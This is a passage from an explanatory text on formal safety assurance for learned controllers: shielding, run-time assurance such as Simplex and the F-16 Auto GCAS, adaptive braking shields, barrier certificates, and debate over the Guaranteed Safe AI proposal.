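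For continuous dynamics, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to the observed motion and uses it to shield the policy. Its guarantee assumes that the true dynamics change smoothly, that the model's error bars are wide enough, and that the distribution of states is close to normal. An assessor would need a reason to believe that each assumption holds for the machine in question.

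### A simple controller in reserve

In run-time assurance, a monitor lets an unverified controller operate and intervenes only when safety requires it. The controller can be a person or a learned policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

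The classic form is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so it can be simple enough to verify (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

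The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet violated any constraint but can no longer avoid doing so. The monitor can look up a safe set computed in advance, much like a shield's winning region. For a complex machine, computing that set may be impossible, but the monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch when the manoeuvre is about to stop working. Auto GCAS does this with a single manoeuvre, the roll and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. For the guarantee to hold indefinitely, the simulated manoeuvre must end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still or, for an aeroplane, flying a holding circle.

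Nesti and colleagues also run the neural network on an ordinary operating system, and the monitor and safe controller on an isolated one with predictable timing. The monitor and safe controller can then keep working if the network's system crashes, is hit by a cyberattack or responds slowly. Nesti and colleagues built this for a pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. They warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

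Operators may turn off a monitor that intervenes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Based on tests with pilots, the designers decided that the system should intervene only with less than 1.5 seconds left. A more cautious monitor would have been safer only if pilots left it on.

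### A braking distance that the road does not allow

A car's emergency braking shows how much can depend on one number in the model. Let $v$ be the speed, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act, and $b$ the deceleration. The car needs a distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is $7.5 + 18.75 \approx 26$ metres. A shield that starts braking while at least that much room remains will provably never let the car hit a stationary obstacle, as long as the model is right.

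If the road is wet and limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs $7.5 + 28.1 \approx 36$ metres to stop. It reaches the obstacle at 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h, even though the proof is correct and the shield worked as designed.

A shield that assumes weaker braking makes the car drive more slowly. With an assumed deceleration of 1 m/s², a rough figure for ice, the shield would require 120 metres of clear road at the same speed. With only 26 metres clear, it would limit the car to 6.8 m/s. An engineer who wants both speed and safety needs a way to find out how hard the car can brake on the road it is on.

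Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this for a train that must stop before a point $e$. In the basic version, a train at position $x$ may accelerate at rate $A$ until the next decision, $T$ seconds later, only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

where $B$ is the braking rate. The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating, and the last is its stopping distance from the new speed. An engineer can prove in a theorem prover that a train under this rule never passes $e$, however long it runs.

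The adaptive version allows for brakes that don't deliver the commanded acceleration. It models the actual acceleration as $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. Noisy measurements narrow the bounds on both, and the shield always assumes the weakest braking within those bounds. It therefore starts out strict and becomes more permissive as the bounds narrow. The proof covers all values of $\theta$ and $\varphi$, so it still holds when the bounds change.

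This method still assumes that actual acceleration depends linearly on commanded acceleration and that the measurement noise has a known distribution. A third version, for tracks of unknown slope, assumes that the slope's effect changes by only a limited amount per metre. A similar assumption about road grip would fail at the edge of an icy patch, where measurements from the dry asphalt behind the car are of little use for predicting grip over the next 30 metres.

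### Certificates for neural controllers

An engineer who knows the dynamics can sometimes prove the learned controller itself safe, without a backup. One tool is a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

1. $h$ is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. $h$ is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where $h$ is at least 0, the controller's action leads only to states where $h$ is still at least 0.

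Under these conditions, a run that starts safe stays safe forever. For a car that is already braking at a distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ works because both terms fall at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. If $b$ is set to 6 m/s² but the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on that road, $h$ falls by $v/3$ per second. It can then drop below zero, which violates the third condition.

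When outcomes are random, the certificate can be a function $B \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average. The supermartingale inequality from the previous section then limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to $B(s_0)$. If some risk is unavoidable at each step, $B$ may rise by up to $c$ per step on average, and the limit over $H$ steps becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) \le B(s_0) + cH.$$

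Such a proof could support a limit of $10^{-8}$ per mission, which would take about 300 million failure-free missions to show by testing. But the averages come from the model's probabilities, which would also have to be accurate enough to support that limit.

Akshay and colleagues note that such conditions can be checked directly when the transition probabilities are known. For neural controllers, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. One program proposes a certificate, another searches for a state that violates the conditions, and the two repeat this until the search proves that no such state exists. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two kinds of search. One translates the dynamics, the network and the conditions into a formula or an optimization problem for an automatic solver. The other checks points across the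 state space and uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change to cover the gaps between them. An aircraft has twelve state variables, so checking it this way would take far too many points. The paper's own method verifies certificates while the system is running.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same division of labour for advanced AI in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. A shield for a water tank fits this description, but the proposal also covers systems far more capable than today's controllers.

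Critics consider the world model the weak point. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof about a mathematical description holds in the physical world only as far as the description is accurate. For some of the dangers people most want to exclude, such as an AI system designing a new pathogen, nobody has a detailed enough model of human biology or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one.

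Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The proposal's defenders, who do not claim certainty about the physical world, argue that a useful model can cover a single application, make cautious approximations and include its own uncertainty. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft.

That reply is convincing for trains, tanks and other systems whose relevant physics engineers can write down and measure. It is weaker for an AI system that acts through people or biology, because a model of these conservative enough to be trustworthy might rule out nearly every useful action.

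The proposal is still mainly a research programme. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for one version, Safeguarded AI. The closest working examples are narrow controllers such as those in this section, whose world models are short enough for a person to read.

Proofs about software are becoming easier to write. They can show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever its input. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of expert work. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, and a separate program rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

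Software suits this kind of proof because a programming language can have exact rules for what each instruction does. The proof assumes little beyond those rules and a correct compiler and processor. If proofs took less work, it should be easier to verify a shield's code, to check certificates and to repeat both after a change. But no language definition fixes how well a tyre grips a wet road, so someone still has to measure the grip. A computer-checked proof that the braking shield's code is correct would be equally valid on a road that allows braking at 6 m/s² and on one that allows only 4 m/s².

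### Progress and bad inputs

A shield for $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ can't ensure that a vehicle reaches its destination. It may let the vehicle stay in the garage forever or block every route to the destination. Brorholt and colleagues tested shields in a simulated task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. As the shield's lookahead grew from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe runs fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2.

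An engineer can add a deadline to the specification, so that the shield also blocks actions after which the vehicle might arrive too late. But this works only if, in the model, the vehicle can arrive on time whatever happens, which is rarely true in traffic. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus mainly on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the mission feasible, for instance whether the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints with its remaining budget.

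Every shield also depends on its inputs. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the shield permits any action that would be safe on an empty road. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems that supply its data. When one of them has failed, it does not start a recovery, which leaves the pilot without its protection. A recovery based on a faulty attitude reading could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

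A monitor can sometimes detect that the model is wrong, because the machine does something the model rules out. Switching to the backup controller then helps only if the backup's proof does not depend on the same error. In the braking example, the road's limit of 4 m/s² is detected only when the car brakes, and by then the car needs ten metres more than it has to stop.
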